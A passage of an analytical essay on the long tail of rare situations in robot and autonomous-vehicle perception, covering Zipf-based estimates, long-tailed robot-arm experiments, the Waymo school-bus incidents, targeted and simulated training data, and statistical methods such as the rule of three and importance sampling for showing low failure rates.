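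In the earlier example of 100,000 encounters with b = 1.5, about 2,000 types occur exactly once. Their average probability is about 1 in 300,000, so together they make up about one in 150 future encounters. If a model gets all of them wrong, it fails in up to one in 150 encounters because of types it could have handled. Types that don't occur in the data at all make up about one encounter in 50.

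Engineers can't easily tell whether a single strange image is the first example of a real type or a mislabelled picture. They often discourage models from memorising so that the models don't learn labelling mistakes, and some privacy methods limit the influence of any one example. When the data contains many rare types, both practices can reduce accuracy on them.

Feldman's theorem is consistent with models learning rare cases. If a model can recognise a fallen motorcyclist from pictures of motorcycles and of people lying down, it doesn't need to memorise an example. Memorising one helps on the road only if the next fallen motorcyclist looks similar enough to count as the same type. The theorem also counts all errors equally, so the 2,000 types might include very few that are dangerous.

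### A robot arm with too few demonstrations

In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how robot arms perform on tasks with few training examples. They took a pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and trained two copies of it further on ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bottle on a rack. One copy's training set had 38 to 47 demonstrations of each task. In the other's, the number fell from 46 for the first task to 5 for the last. They tested each copy 90 times per task.

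| Task | Demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl next to the plate, onto the plate | 46 → 46 | 79% → 57% |
| Ketchup into the basket | 42 → 15 | 68% → 57% |
| Soup into the basket | 47 → 11 | 69% → 14% |
| Plate to the front of the stove | 39 → 9 | 29% → 26% |
| Bowl onto the cabinet | 47 → 8 | 52% → 0% |
| Wine bottle onto the rack | 38 → 5 | 11% → 0% |

For the seven tasks with the fewest demonstrations, Zhu and colleagues counted failures before the arm reached the object separately from those afterwards. With the long-tailed data, the risk of failing during the approach was 4.01 times as high, and the risk of failing later, among attempts that got past the approach, was 1.64 times as high. They conclude that scarce data mainly harm the model's spatial reasoning, because the approach depends most on judging where the object is relative to the arm.

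The ratios exaggerate the contrast because a risk that starts at 51% cannot quadruple. The average risk of failing during the approach rose from 13% to 44%, and the average risk of failing later rose from 51% to 81%, so both increased by about 30 percentage points.

The balanced training set also has more demonstrations in total, 435 compared with 154 in the long-tailed set. The first task had 46 demonstrations in both sets, but its success rate was 79% with the balanced set and 57% with the long-tailed one. The balanced set's extra demonstrations of other tasks apparently helped with this task too. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of having fewer demonstrations overall and an uneven distribution.

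Zhu and colleagues then tried showing the model the scarce demonstrations more often during training. Average success was 26.5% without this repetition and 25.1%, 25.1% and 27.1% with three versions of it. Repetition gives a rare task more weight, but it adds no demonstrations with a bottle in a new position. They also created new demonstrations by placing objects from scarce tasks into approach movements from common ones, and adapted the written instructions to match. With these added, average success rose to 36.1%. On a real arm with six tasks, the same method raised success from 39.1% to 54.1%.

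The experiment shows that a model can be trained repeatedly on examples of a task and still fail at it every time. It doesn't test the signal-to-noise formula, because five demonstrations out of 154 is about 3%, which is common compared with road accidents. A failure in the experiment also only leaves a task unfinished.

### Waymo and the school buses

A series of incidents in the United States shows that a known failure can continue after a company has studied it and released a fix. Drivers there generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi stopped beside such a bus but then drove around the front of it and down its other side, near pupils who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October.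 NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had likely happened before.

In Austin, the school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses by late November. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a software fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were travelling to and from them. Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

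Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software version that most of the fleet received in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software classified some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as being in its way, and those cars drove on. Waymo installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

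The district reported five more illegal passes in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, although some of those cars may not yet have received the final correction. A missing correction cannot explain a pass on 19 December, when a car apparently slowed without stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* put the total at 22 or more, with children visible in seven of the videos. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

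In December, Waymo also met the district to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). Waymo may have wanted to check how well its cars recognised the buses' signals, though it didn't say that recognition was at fault.

The pass on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. The car stopped correctly, but a remote assistant then gave it a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils in clear daylight, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school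 bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, and the car behind it followed. It is unclear why the Waymo car requested help, and in March the NTSB had not yet determined the cause.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said the correction was complete. But in Austin, 19 of the 24 passes counted by mid-January had occurred by late November, so NHTSA presumably knows of later incidents or counts incidents differently. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, which suggests an improvement, but schools are closed for much of the summer and police may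 not cite every pass.

School buses are common, so this is not a clear example of a rare case that a perception system failed to learn. Waymo said its cars encountered them thousands of times a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If that meant 3,000 encounters a week over the first 13 weeks of the school year, the 19 passes in Austin alone would amount to about one per 2,000 encounters nationwide. Particular combinations of lights, road layout and traffic may have been rare, but nobody has published evidence of that.

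Perception may not have been the cause either. According to Waymo, a car could recognise the bus, its lights and its stop arm and still drive on because it misjudged what the bus was about to do. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how the cars detect and classify stopped school buses and about the role of remote assistance, so it was considering several explanations. The later passes may also have had different causes from the earlier ones.

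The case does count against the assumption that each repair works the first time. If each repair works with probability s, and engineers try again after every new failure, a type of failure will occur 1/s times on average before it is eliminated. For s = 0.8 that is 1.25 times, which would barely change the earlier calculations, while for s = 0.1 it is ten times. Waymo's cars meet so many school buses that an incomplete repair became apparent within weeks. If a situation arises only once in the delivery fleet's 150 million hours, the company could install a repair that doesn't work and not find out before it retires its last robot.

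## Replies from more miles, more varied data, simulation and generalisation

People who think more training data would prevent these failures can accept that large fleets will meet very rare events. They can still argue that there are few enough dangerous types of event to collect, that companies can choose what data they get instead of relying on what their robots happen to meet, or that a system can handle types of event it hasn't seen. The last reply is the strongest, because it would work however heavy the tail of rare events is.

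### Ten billion miles

In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that safe driving without supervision requires roughly 10 billion miles of training data, according to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*. He had previously said 6 billion, and Tesla had accumulated about 7 billion by the time he raised the figure, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026). The miles come from customers' cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that drives while the owner watches the road and remains responsible.

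Ten billion miles is still finite, so the reply works only if premise 2 is false. There would have to be few enough types of dangerous situation, and each type would have to be common enough, for 10 billion miles to include sufficient examples of them all.

Tesla passed the figure in May, when its safety page listed 10.03 billion miles, over 3.7 billion of them in cities. The fleet was adding about 29 million miles a day. Customers still had to supervise their cars. By then Musk had postponed unsupervised driving for them to the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).

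Tesla's own taxi service grew quickly in the meantime. Texas's register of automated vehicles listed 42 Teslas in late May, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026), and 1,507 on 17 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though not every registered car carries passengers. By 12 November the taxis ran around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, while those in San Francisco still had supervision, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). On 19 November Tesla opened public rides in Dallas in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026).

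It is unclear which miles Musk meant. Carscoops and Electrek compared his figure with Tesla's counter, which measures the distance driven with FSD switched on. But he wrote "training data", and Tesla does not have to train on every mile its cars drive, so the training set could be much smaller than the counter's total. It could also include miles that people drove themselves. Depending on which miles count, Tesla met the condition in May, met it earlier or has not met it yet.

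The taxi service's success or failure won't show whether data can eliminate catastrophic failures. The service could succeed with a failure rate above zero, if passengers and regulators accept that rate, and it could fail for reasons other than a lack of data. The distances driven so far are also short. In Dallas the taxis drove 608,130 miles without a safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October, according to Teslarati. By Tesla's own figure, the average American driver has one major collision per 660,000 miles, so such a driver would have about a 40% chance of covering the Dallas distance without one.

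There is also no reason to expect a sudden change at 10 billion miles. If situation types follow Zipf's law with b = 1.5, and encounters increase in proportion to miles, going from 6 to 10 billion miles lowers the unseen mass by about 16%. A tenfold cut from that level would take 1,000 times as many miles, or about 940 years at 29 million miles a day. With b = 2, the same cut would take about 94 years.

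### More kinds of collector

A fleet that keeps driving the same streets mostly records the same things. Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, argue that robot companies should therefore find more people to collect data rather than get more data from the same people. This contradicts the second half of premise 3, that collectors gather data largely as they occur in the world.

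They define a situation as a combination of the robot's own state, its task and its surroundings. A familiar task in an unfamiliar kitchen is therefore a new situation. The robot's expected success is

G = p_seen × G_seen + p_unseen × G_unseen

where p_seen and p_unseen are the shares of situations that the training data do and do not cover, and G_seen and G_unseen are the success rates in each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data cover 70% of situations, and that the robot succeeds in 95% of those and in half of the others. Overall it succeeds in 81.5%. Perfecting it in the covered situations would raise this to only 85%, while halving the uncovered share would raise it to about 88%.

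To model the effect of more contributors, Felix and Yanase let q(s) be the chance that a randomly chosen contributor's setting includes situation s. If P(s) is the probability of that situation and the K contributors are independent, then

expected unseen mass = Σ P(s) × (1 − q(s))^K

Suppose one home in 200 has a stairlift. A team that films in 20 homes has a 90% chance of choosing only homes without one, and then it will never record a stairlift, however many hours it films. If it films in 1,000 homes, the chance of missing stairlifts is below 1%.

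This is a good reason to prefer new homes to more hours in old ones, but the unseen mass still declines slowly, because the formula is the same as the one for n encounters, with contributors in place of encounters. A hazard present in one home in a million would still be missing from 10,000 homes with 99% probability. Felix and Yanase acknowledge that progress is slowest for situations few contributors can reach. They also write that diversity drives the unseen mass towards zero, but this is true only if every situation is within some contributor's reach. Where q(s) is zero, adding contributors makes no difference. Few people would let a robot practise beside a toddler and a pan of boiling oil, for example. Felix and Yanase propose generating such scenes artificially.

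The formula also leaves out how many hours each person contributes, so it can't establish the paper's central hypothesis that a new contributor is worth more than more hours from an existing one. Felix and Yanase have yet to test that hypothesis, and are developing the low-cost robot and the platform through which contributors would supply data. Their estimate of $3.50 per contributed hour, compared with $50 to $200 for paid collection, assumes that attracting a developer costs as much as attracting a player to an online game.

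Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared more hours with more variety in *Ego4WAM*, using egocentric video, which people film from their own viewpoint while working with their hands. They trained a model to predict both the next moments of a video and the movements a robot should make, then adapted it to RoboDojo, a benchmark of manipulation tasks for robot arms that gives credit for partial progress.

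| Training video | Hours | Generalisation score | Score on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 most common tasks | 1,000 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| The same 500 tasks | 4,000 | 7.8 | 16.2 |
| 6,000 tasks | 12,000 | 7.0 | 16.2 |

Increasing the number of tasks from 500 to 6,000 helped no more than quadrupling the hours on the original 500, although it used three times as much video. Scores on precise movements fell as rarer tasks were added. When total hours were held equal, at either 2,000 or 4,000, training on the common tasks alone also gave better results on several measures. Sun and colleagues recommend good coverage of common behaviour before adding many sparse tasks.

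So more varied data isn't always better than a larger amount of data. But every model had the same number of training steps, so the one with 12,000 hours of video got less training on each hour. The study also varied tasks, not contributors or homes, so it doesn't test Felix and Yanase's hypothesis.

Varied data helped much more when it filled a known gap in the training data. In another experiment by Sun and colleagues, a real robot arm learned from 300 demonstrations to put objects into a basket. It succeeded in 60% of trials under familiar conditions, in 10% with new objects and in none with new surroundings. Adding recordings of people handling the new objects raised success with those objects to 60%. Recordings from the new surroundings raised success there to 20%. In both cases the team knew which conditions the test would include.

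### Naming a failure and collecting its variations

A company can also search for what its model gets wrong and train on that. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye, who argue that rare situations get lost in the noise of ordinary training, propose one such method, which they call scenario boosting. As with collecting more varied data, the training data need not match how often situations occur in the world. The method also addresses the problem that a rare failure adds little to the average loss.

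Let s be a scenario that someone can describe in words, such as a motorcyclist lying in the road, and let G(s) be a source of variations on it. Training then looks for values θ that

minimise over θ: max over s of the average of L(f_θ(x), y) for (x, y) from G(s)

The model's score is its average loss in its worst scenario, so even a very rare scenario determines the whole score if the model handles it worst.

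The idea comes from boosting, an older technique that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. Boosting works badly when some labels are wrong, because a mislabelled image keeps gaining weight. Averaging over many variations of a scenario greatly reduces the effect of a single bad label.

Mobileye's tool for this, Meteor, combines a model that can interpret images and text with a searchable index of millions of hours of driving. It works in a loop:

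1. Meteor examines a failure on the training set and proposes a cause. In one example, the detector seemed to need a visible head, torso and legs to recognise a person.
2. It writes search queries that should find more cases, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
3. It retrieves matching recordings. If there are too few, a generative model produces artificial ones, and can change the weather or the time of day.
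4. It runs the detector on the collection. If the loss is significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the proposed cause and adds the collection to the training data.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail is huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". They report no measured improvement from Meteor. Koopman, by contrast, writes that companies have realised, after spending tens of billions of dollars, that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. He adds that retraining on an edge case may not fix it, and suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to correct.

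Even if every type of failure can be listed, the list may be very long. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word descriptions, though most are nonsense. The disagreement is about how many types one name can cover. "Person with some body parts hidden" could include people behind car bonnets, under blankets and carrying large boxes. If training on that name fixes them all, thousands of types disappear together, and a manageable list might be enough, as it was when Koopman's 100,000 surprises fell into groups of 1,000.

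But a scenario's average loss can hide a narrower failure. Suppose the detector always misses people completely covered by a blanket, and they appear in 2% of the scenario's variations. The average may still look normal, so Meteor would not select the scenario for further training. Someone would have to name the narrower scenario separately, and the list of scenarios grows each time this happens.

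The loop also starts with failures on recorded data, so it can't start from a situation absent from Mobileye's recordings. A language model could instead suggest scenarios from general knowledge, which might find some of the missing situations.

### How much targeted training has helped

In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of training on observed failures. Their robot arm performed four tabletop tasks, including stacking bowls and putting a block in a drawer. When it failed, a model that interprets video identified the first mistake and its likely cause. The system then rebuilt the scene in simulation, varied the conditions linked to the failure and trained the arm on the results.

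The team compared this with spending an hour collecting new demonstrations on the real robot, and with simulation that varied conditions broadly instead of around the failures. Each percentage in the table comes from 80 real trials.

| Training | Familiar conditions | Observed failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.5% | 26.25% |
| New real demonstrations | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| Simulation, varied broadly | 87.5% | 77.5% |
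| Simulation, varied around the failures | 93.75% | 90% |

This is strong evidence that known failures can be repaired with little effort, at least in tabletop tasks. The third row is more informative about failures nobody has observed, because broad variation tripled the success rate in these failure cases without targeting them. A company can vary everything its simulator allows without knowing what will go wrong.

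In a separate test on 80 recordings, the video model of Yu and colleagues identified both the stage and the cause of failure in 69 at the first attempt and in another five at the second. The remaining six involved slight camera shifts or changes in lighting, which are common causes of perception errors.

Changing the training method can also get more out of the same data. In *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the uneven set of 154 demonstrations described in the previous section. They found that when a model lacks clear visual evidence for a rare task, it tends to make the movement it knows from a common task. Their method hides the tenth of the image that seems most relevant to the instruction and the movement, then compares the model's predictions with that part visible and hidden. Training then strengthens the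 connection between that part of the image and the correct movement, most of all for the rarest tasks.

With one model, the method raised average success from 40.8% to 53.0%, most of the way to the 57.2% the same model reached with a balanced set of 435 demonstrations. It made up very little of the gap on the rarest task, where success rose from 0% to 2.4%, compared with 26.2% for the balanced set. Success on the three rarest tasks together rose from 16.2% to 23.5%. (Chen and colleagues give a larger increase, from 11.3%, but 11.3% is a rival method's result.)

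Artificial images can add examples where real ones are scarce. In *One Image is All You Need*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2026) started from a photograph of a rare object. One model described the scene, a second wrote plausible variations of the description, and an image generator turned these into images. The team added 20 to 100 of them for each of six rare classes, taken from roadworks and from obstacles on water. The scores are average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

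| Class | Real training images | Test images | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 69 | 44 | 0.106 | 0.199 |
| Police vehicle | 87 | 45 | 0.276 | 0.258 |
| Bike lane | 61 | 26 | 0.468 | 0.483 |
| Other roadwork objects | 48 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.131 |
| Animal | 72 | 4 | 0.084 | 0.198 |
| Float | 20 | 3 | 0.000 | 0.384 |

The mean rose from 0.156 to 0.276, but more than half of the increase comes from floats, which appear in only three test images. Without floats, the mean rose from 0.187 to 0.254. The artificial images also lowered the score for swimmers, a class the team had not added to, from 0.359 to 0.207. The detector is therefore hardly safer, although it finds more floating debris. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it began to confuse swimmers with other small objects on the water.

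### Can a generator produce what nobody has named?

In Zeng and colleagues' work, people chose the six classes and supplied a photograph of each. Mobileye defines a reproducible error as a scenario its tool can name. Both methods are therefore limited to things that a person or a model has already identified.

A simulator that chooses conditions at random has no such limit on combinations. Nobody has to specify each combination or wait for it to occur in the real world. In the earlier model of an encounter with a person, ten features with five values each gave 9.8 million combinations. The rarest, in which all ten features have unusual values, each occur once in 10 trillion real encounters. If a simulator gives every value the same chance, each combination occurs on average once in 9.8 million simulated encounters. After 160 million simulated encounters, we would expect fewer than one combination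 to be missing.

This is probably the best argument for simulation, and it greatly weakens premise 3. But the simulator can vary only the features its designers included. If its traffic signals always have a plain background, none of the 160 million encounters will have a lit billboard behind the signal, which Starship suggested as a cause of the accident in Tallinn. Simulation replaces the problem of missing combinations with that of missing features. There should be far fewer features than combinations, so this is real progress, but there is no test for whether the list of features is complete.

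A generator that learns from recordings might include billboards without anyone listing them. World models, which learn to predict how a scene will change, are one example. But a learned generator's training set is also finite, and if it contains few examples of rare things, the generator will probably produce them badly or seldom.

The images also need correct labels. Zeng and colleagues used an existing detector to label their artificial images automatically. If such a detector misses a strange object, the object enters the training data as background, and the new model learns to ignore it. Simulators built from explicit objects avoid this problem because the software can label each object it places, but their scenes have to be realistic enough. Across eight tasks and 24 trained models, Yu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between success in their reconstructed scenes and success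 on the real robot, which is useful but far from exact.

### Handling situations nobody has seen

People routinely deal with unfamiliar situations. Electrek points out that even the best human drivers have not met every scenario in the "almost infinite" tail of driving, but they can handle a wide range safely. If a perception system could do the same, premise 4 would fail, and the heaviness of the tail and the gaps in the training data would matter much less.

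Koopman agrees that people have edge cases too, but he writes that they find a way to cope, partly because they understand the world well enough to extrapolate. They also notice when something feels wrong and reduce the risk while they work out what to do. In his view, machine learning has no common sense and imitates it unevenly at best.

There is some evidence that broad knowledge helps robots with unfamiliar tasks. Sun and colleagues list RoboDojo results for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It did best on the tasks that test generalisation, but succeeded in only 30.5% of attempts. The next best, a robot model from Xiaomi trained on 100,000 hours of egocentric video and 7,200 hours of robot data, succeeded in 17.0%. On tasks that require precision, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 4.0% of attempts, compared with 22.25% for the model of Sun and colleagues.

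Broad training can also help a system learn more from a few examples. Sun and colleagues trained a robot arm to fold a cloth using 20 robot demonstrations and 500 human ones, and it performed poorly. When they first trained the model on many unrelated tasks, the same demonstrations were enough for 80% success under familiar conditions. This weakens the part of premise 4 about types that a system has seen but not learned.

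Other results support premise 4. Yu and colleagues started from π0.5, a robot model that already had broad training. π0.5 failed in all 20 attempts when the drawer faced a different way from the demonstrations. They think it had learned movements for one orientation instead of how drawers work. However, they tested it in conditions where it was known to have failed, so its 26.25% success rate in those conditions probably understates how well it handles new conditions in general.

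These experiments involve robot arms, and a failure usually means an unfinished task, so they are weak evidence about how often a vehicle would injure someone in an unfamiliar situation. But they make it reasonable to ask how far good generalisation would help.

Suppose that a perception system handles 99% of encounters with unseen types correctly. The rate of failures in unseen types is then

(1 − 0.99) × unseen mass

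With b = 1.5, the numbers are as follows.

| Encounters recorded | Encounters of an unseen type | Failures in unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 110 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 110,000 |

Generalisation divides the failure rate by 100 in every row. Without it, the company would need a million times as much data to achieve the same reduction. But with or without generalisation, each further tenfold drop in the failure rate takes 1,000 times as much data.

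For the delivery fleet, about 500 encounters a day of an unseen type would lead to about five failures a day. If one failure in 50 causes severe harm, as in the earlier invented figures, the fleet would have about 30 catastrophic events in a year of 300 working days. To get below one a year, the system would have to handle about 99.97% of these encounters correctly.

More data could also improve generalisation and raise the success rate above 99%. If the share of unseen encounters that the system gets wrong fell at the same rate as the unseen mass, a tenfold cut in failures would take about 32 times as much data instead of 1,000 times. But the types that remain unseen after a billion encounters may be stranger and harder to handle than those that remain after a thousand.

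An average of 99% could also conceal reproducible failures, if the system handles most unseen types perfectly and fails every time in the rest.

The claim that data cannot eliminate catastrophic failures would be false if a system handled every dangerous unseen type correctly, and none of the calculations rules this out. A robot that treats every solid object as an obstacle can correctly stop for one it doesn't recognise, such as a Christmas tree. But this works only where the sensors register the danger and stopping is the right response. It doesn't help when the robot misreads a signal, its sensors miss a glass door or it stops on tram tracks.

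Premise 4 therefore depends on evidence about particular systems, which is hard to collect. To estimate success on unseen situations, Felix and Yanase plan to keep some objects, surroundings and tasks out of training, test the robot on them, and weight the results by how often people request each kind of task. This test is sensible, but it can only include situations someone has thought of, and a robot may do better on those than on the situations nobody has thought of.

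## Showing that the remaining failure rate is low enough

If more training data cannot remove every dangerous failure, a company can try to show that the remaining ones are rare enough to accept. Showing this may be harder than making them rare, because rarer failures take longer to measure.

### The rule of three

Suppose that some identical robots work for T hours in total without a catastrophic failure. If the true rate is λ per hour, the lifetime formula gives a chance of e^(−λT) for this clean record. To find the rate at which the chance is 5%, we solve

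e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T

If the failure rate were above 3/T, a failure-free record of length T would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/T a 95% upper limit on the rate and call the formula the rule of three.

To show that the delivery robot in the invented example causes less than one catastrophic event per million hours, the company needs 3 million hours, or 200 robot lifetimes, of operation without one. A hundred test robots, each working 3,000 hours a year, would need ten years to log that many hours. The full fleet of 10,000 would need 30 working days, but the company needs the evidence before it decides whether to release the fleet.

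A single event during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/T, so the company then needs 4.7 million hours. Even a robot twice as safe as the target requires, with one event per 2 million hours, has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without an event.

Americans drive around 80 million miles for every road death (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). By the same calculation, a driverless car would need 240 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement takes far more miles. If the car caused 20% fewer deaths, the expected difference would exceed the usual margin of random error only after about 6 billion miles, and if it caused 5% fewer, only after about 120 billion.

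These figures fall within the range given in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation. According to its abstract, reprinted in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), the distance needed is hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test fleets of the time would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, and that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

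### An old problem in aviation

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades earlier. A common requirement for critical airliner equipment is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would run for an average of 114 years before one of them failed.

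Even if engineers extrapolate from the failures they have already fixed, showing that a program is reliable enough can take far too much testing. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across six such programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

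Butler and Finelli found one exception, where engineers can test enough inputs because the system rarely receives one and each takes little time to test. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process many inputs a second, but it might help with a robot if we count each encounter with a person as one input. The 3 million hours include about 15 million encounters. If a simulator could run one encounter per second on each of 1,000 computers, the test would take about four hours.

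Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. But they say other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test is realistic and whether its results are judged correctly. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They still think nobody can show that a system meets some requirements before it enters service.

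### Held-back data and software updates

Test data held back from training provide much weaker evidence. Suppose the company records a million encounters and holds back 100,000 at random, and the detector misses nobody in them. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 misses per 100,000 encounters. At five encounters an hour, that is 150 misses per million hours. If one miss in 50 causes severe harm, as in the earlier invented figures, the limit is 3 catastrophic events per million hours, which is three times the target.

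The held-back data also have the same gaps as the training data. A situation type that occurs once in 10 million encounters has a 1% chance of appearing in the held-back data and a 10% chance of appearing anywhere in the recordings. If the company recorded everything in summer, neither set contains snow, and holding back more summer recordings would not help.

A software update weakens even the evidence from real operation, as with Amazon's drones. Littlewood and Strigini write that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only long failure-free use of the new version can rule this out. In Zipper's article, Koopman suggests that robotaxi companies "reset the odometer" for safety data after a major update.

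Restarting the count of failure-free hours from zero may be too strict after a small change. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an update introduces a fault that causes one catastrophic event per 10,000 hours. On average, this adds one event per million hours, which equals the entire target rate. Running the new version for about 46,000 hours without a catastrophic event would reduce the chance of such a fault from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. A hundred robots could complete those hours in 46 working days. The trial could miss new faults that cause catastrophic events much less often, although each of these would also do less harm.

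### What earlier evidence can add

A Bayesian analysis combines test results with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test. In a simple version, the prior has the same effect as T₀ earlier hours without failure, and the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(T₀ + T). If the company has 4 million hours without failure from a previous model and counts half of them as relevant, it needs only one million more to meet its target. But the company has to judge what fraction is relevant, and its interest in selling robots might lead it to choose too high a fraction.

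We can also calculate how well a clean record predicts the future. If every rate seemed equally likely before the test, the chance of another t hours without failure after T clean hours is

T/(T + t)

After 3 million clean hours, the delivery fleet would have about a 2% chance (3/153) of completing its 150 million hours without a catastrophic event. A test long enough to meet the target therefore provides little evidence about whether the whole fleet will avoid catastrophic events.

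Littlewood and Strigini also recommend considering the probability that a program has no faults at all. Suppose reviewers start by thinking that a system is equally likely to never fail dangerously or to fail dangerously once per million hours. After 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, the probability that it never fails dangerously rises to 95%. That starting assumption could make sense for a short program that engineers can check line by line, but it is much less plausible for a perception model with millions of adjustable values, working in streets that nobody has fully described.

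### Making rare failures common in simulation

Simulation can save time by producing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality and then correcting for this. The method is called importance sampling. If p(x) is the real probability of situation x and q(x) its probability in the simulator, then

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

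Suppose low sun shines into the robot's cameras in 1 encounter in 10,000. The robot would then miss the person 1 time in 10, and it would never miss anyone otherwise. The true rate is 1 miss in 100,000 encounters. A simulation of 10,000 ordinary encounters would most likely contain no misses.

Now suppose the engineers put low sun in half of the 10,000 encounters. They would see about 500 misses. Low sun is 5,000 times as common in this simulation as in reality, so each miss counts as 1/5,000 of a miss. The total is 0.1 misses in 10,000 encounters, or 1 in 100,000, which is the true rate. The typical error is about 4%, and ordinary simulation would need about 53 million encounters to be as precise.

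But the engineers need to know which conditions cause misses. Suppose that lit billboards cause just as many misses as low sun, but nobody suspects it. The true rate is then 2 in 100,000. Billboards still appear in the simulation at their natural frequency, so there is about a 95% chance that it contains no misses in ordinary light, in which case the estimate is half the true rate. If one such miss does occur, it counts as two, and the estimate is about ten times too high. *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) warns that a poor choice of sampling distribution can make the estimate less precise than ordinary simulation.

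DNV, which provides safety assurance, describes a way to reduce this problem in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. After each test, a simple model updates its estimate of where safe behaviour ends, and the next tests concentrate on that boundary. Some tests still sample conditions at their natural frequencies in case the model is wrong. In simulations of a car following another car and of a drone holding its height, this method gave tighter upper limits on the failure rate than ordinary sampling. DNV says the limits still depend on a realistic simulator and on the right frequencies for operating conditions.

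Other researchers search for failures in order to repair them. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) alternates between searching for plausible, harmful conditions and adjusting the robot's controls to cope with them. The search is repeated after each repair because the old failures no longer show where the new version is weak. In hardware tests, which included a one-tenth-scale car steering by camera, safety improved up to fivefold. That is good evidence that simulation can find real weaknesses, but we cannot tell from it how often the repaired car would fail.

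### A proof with a threshold

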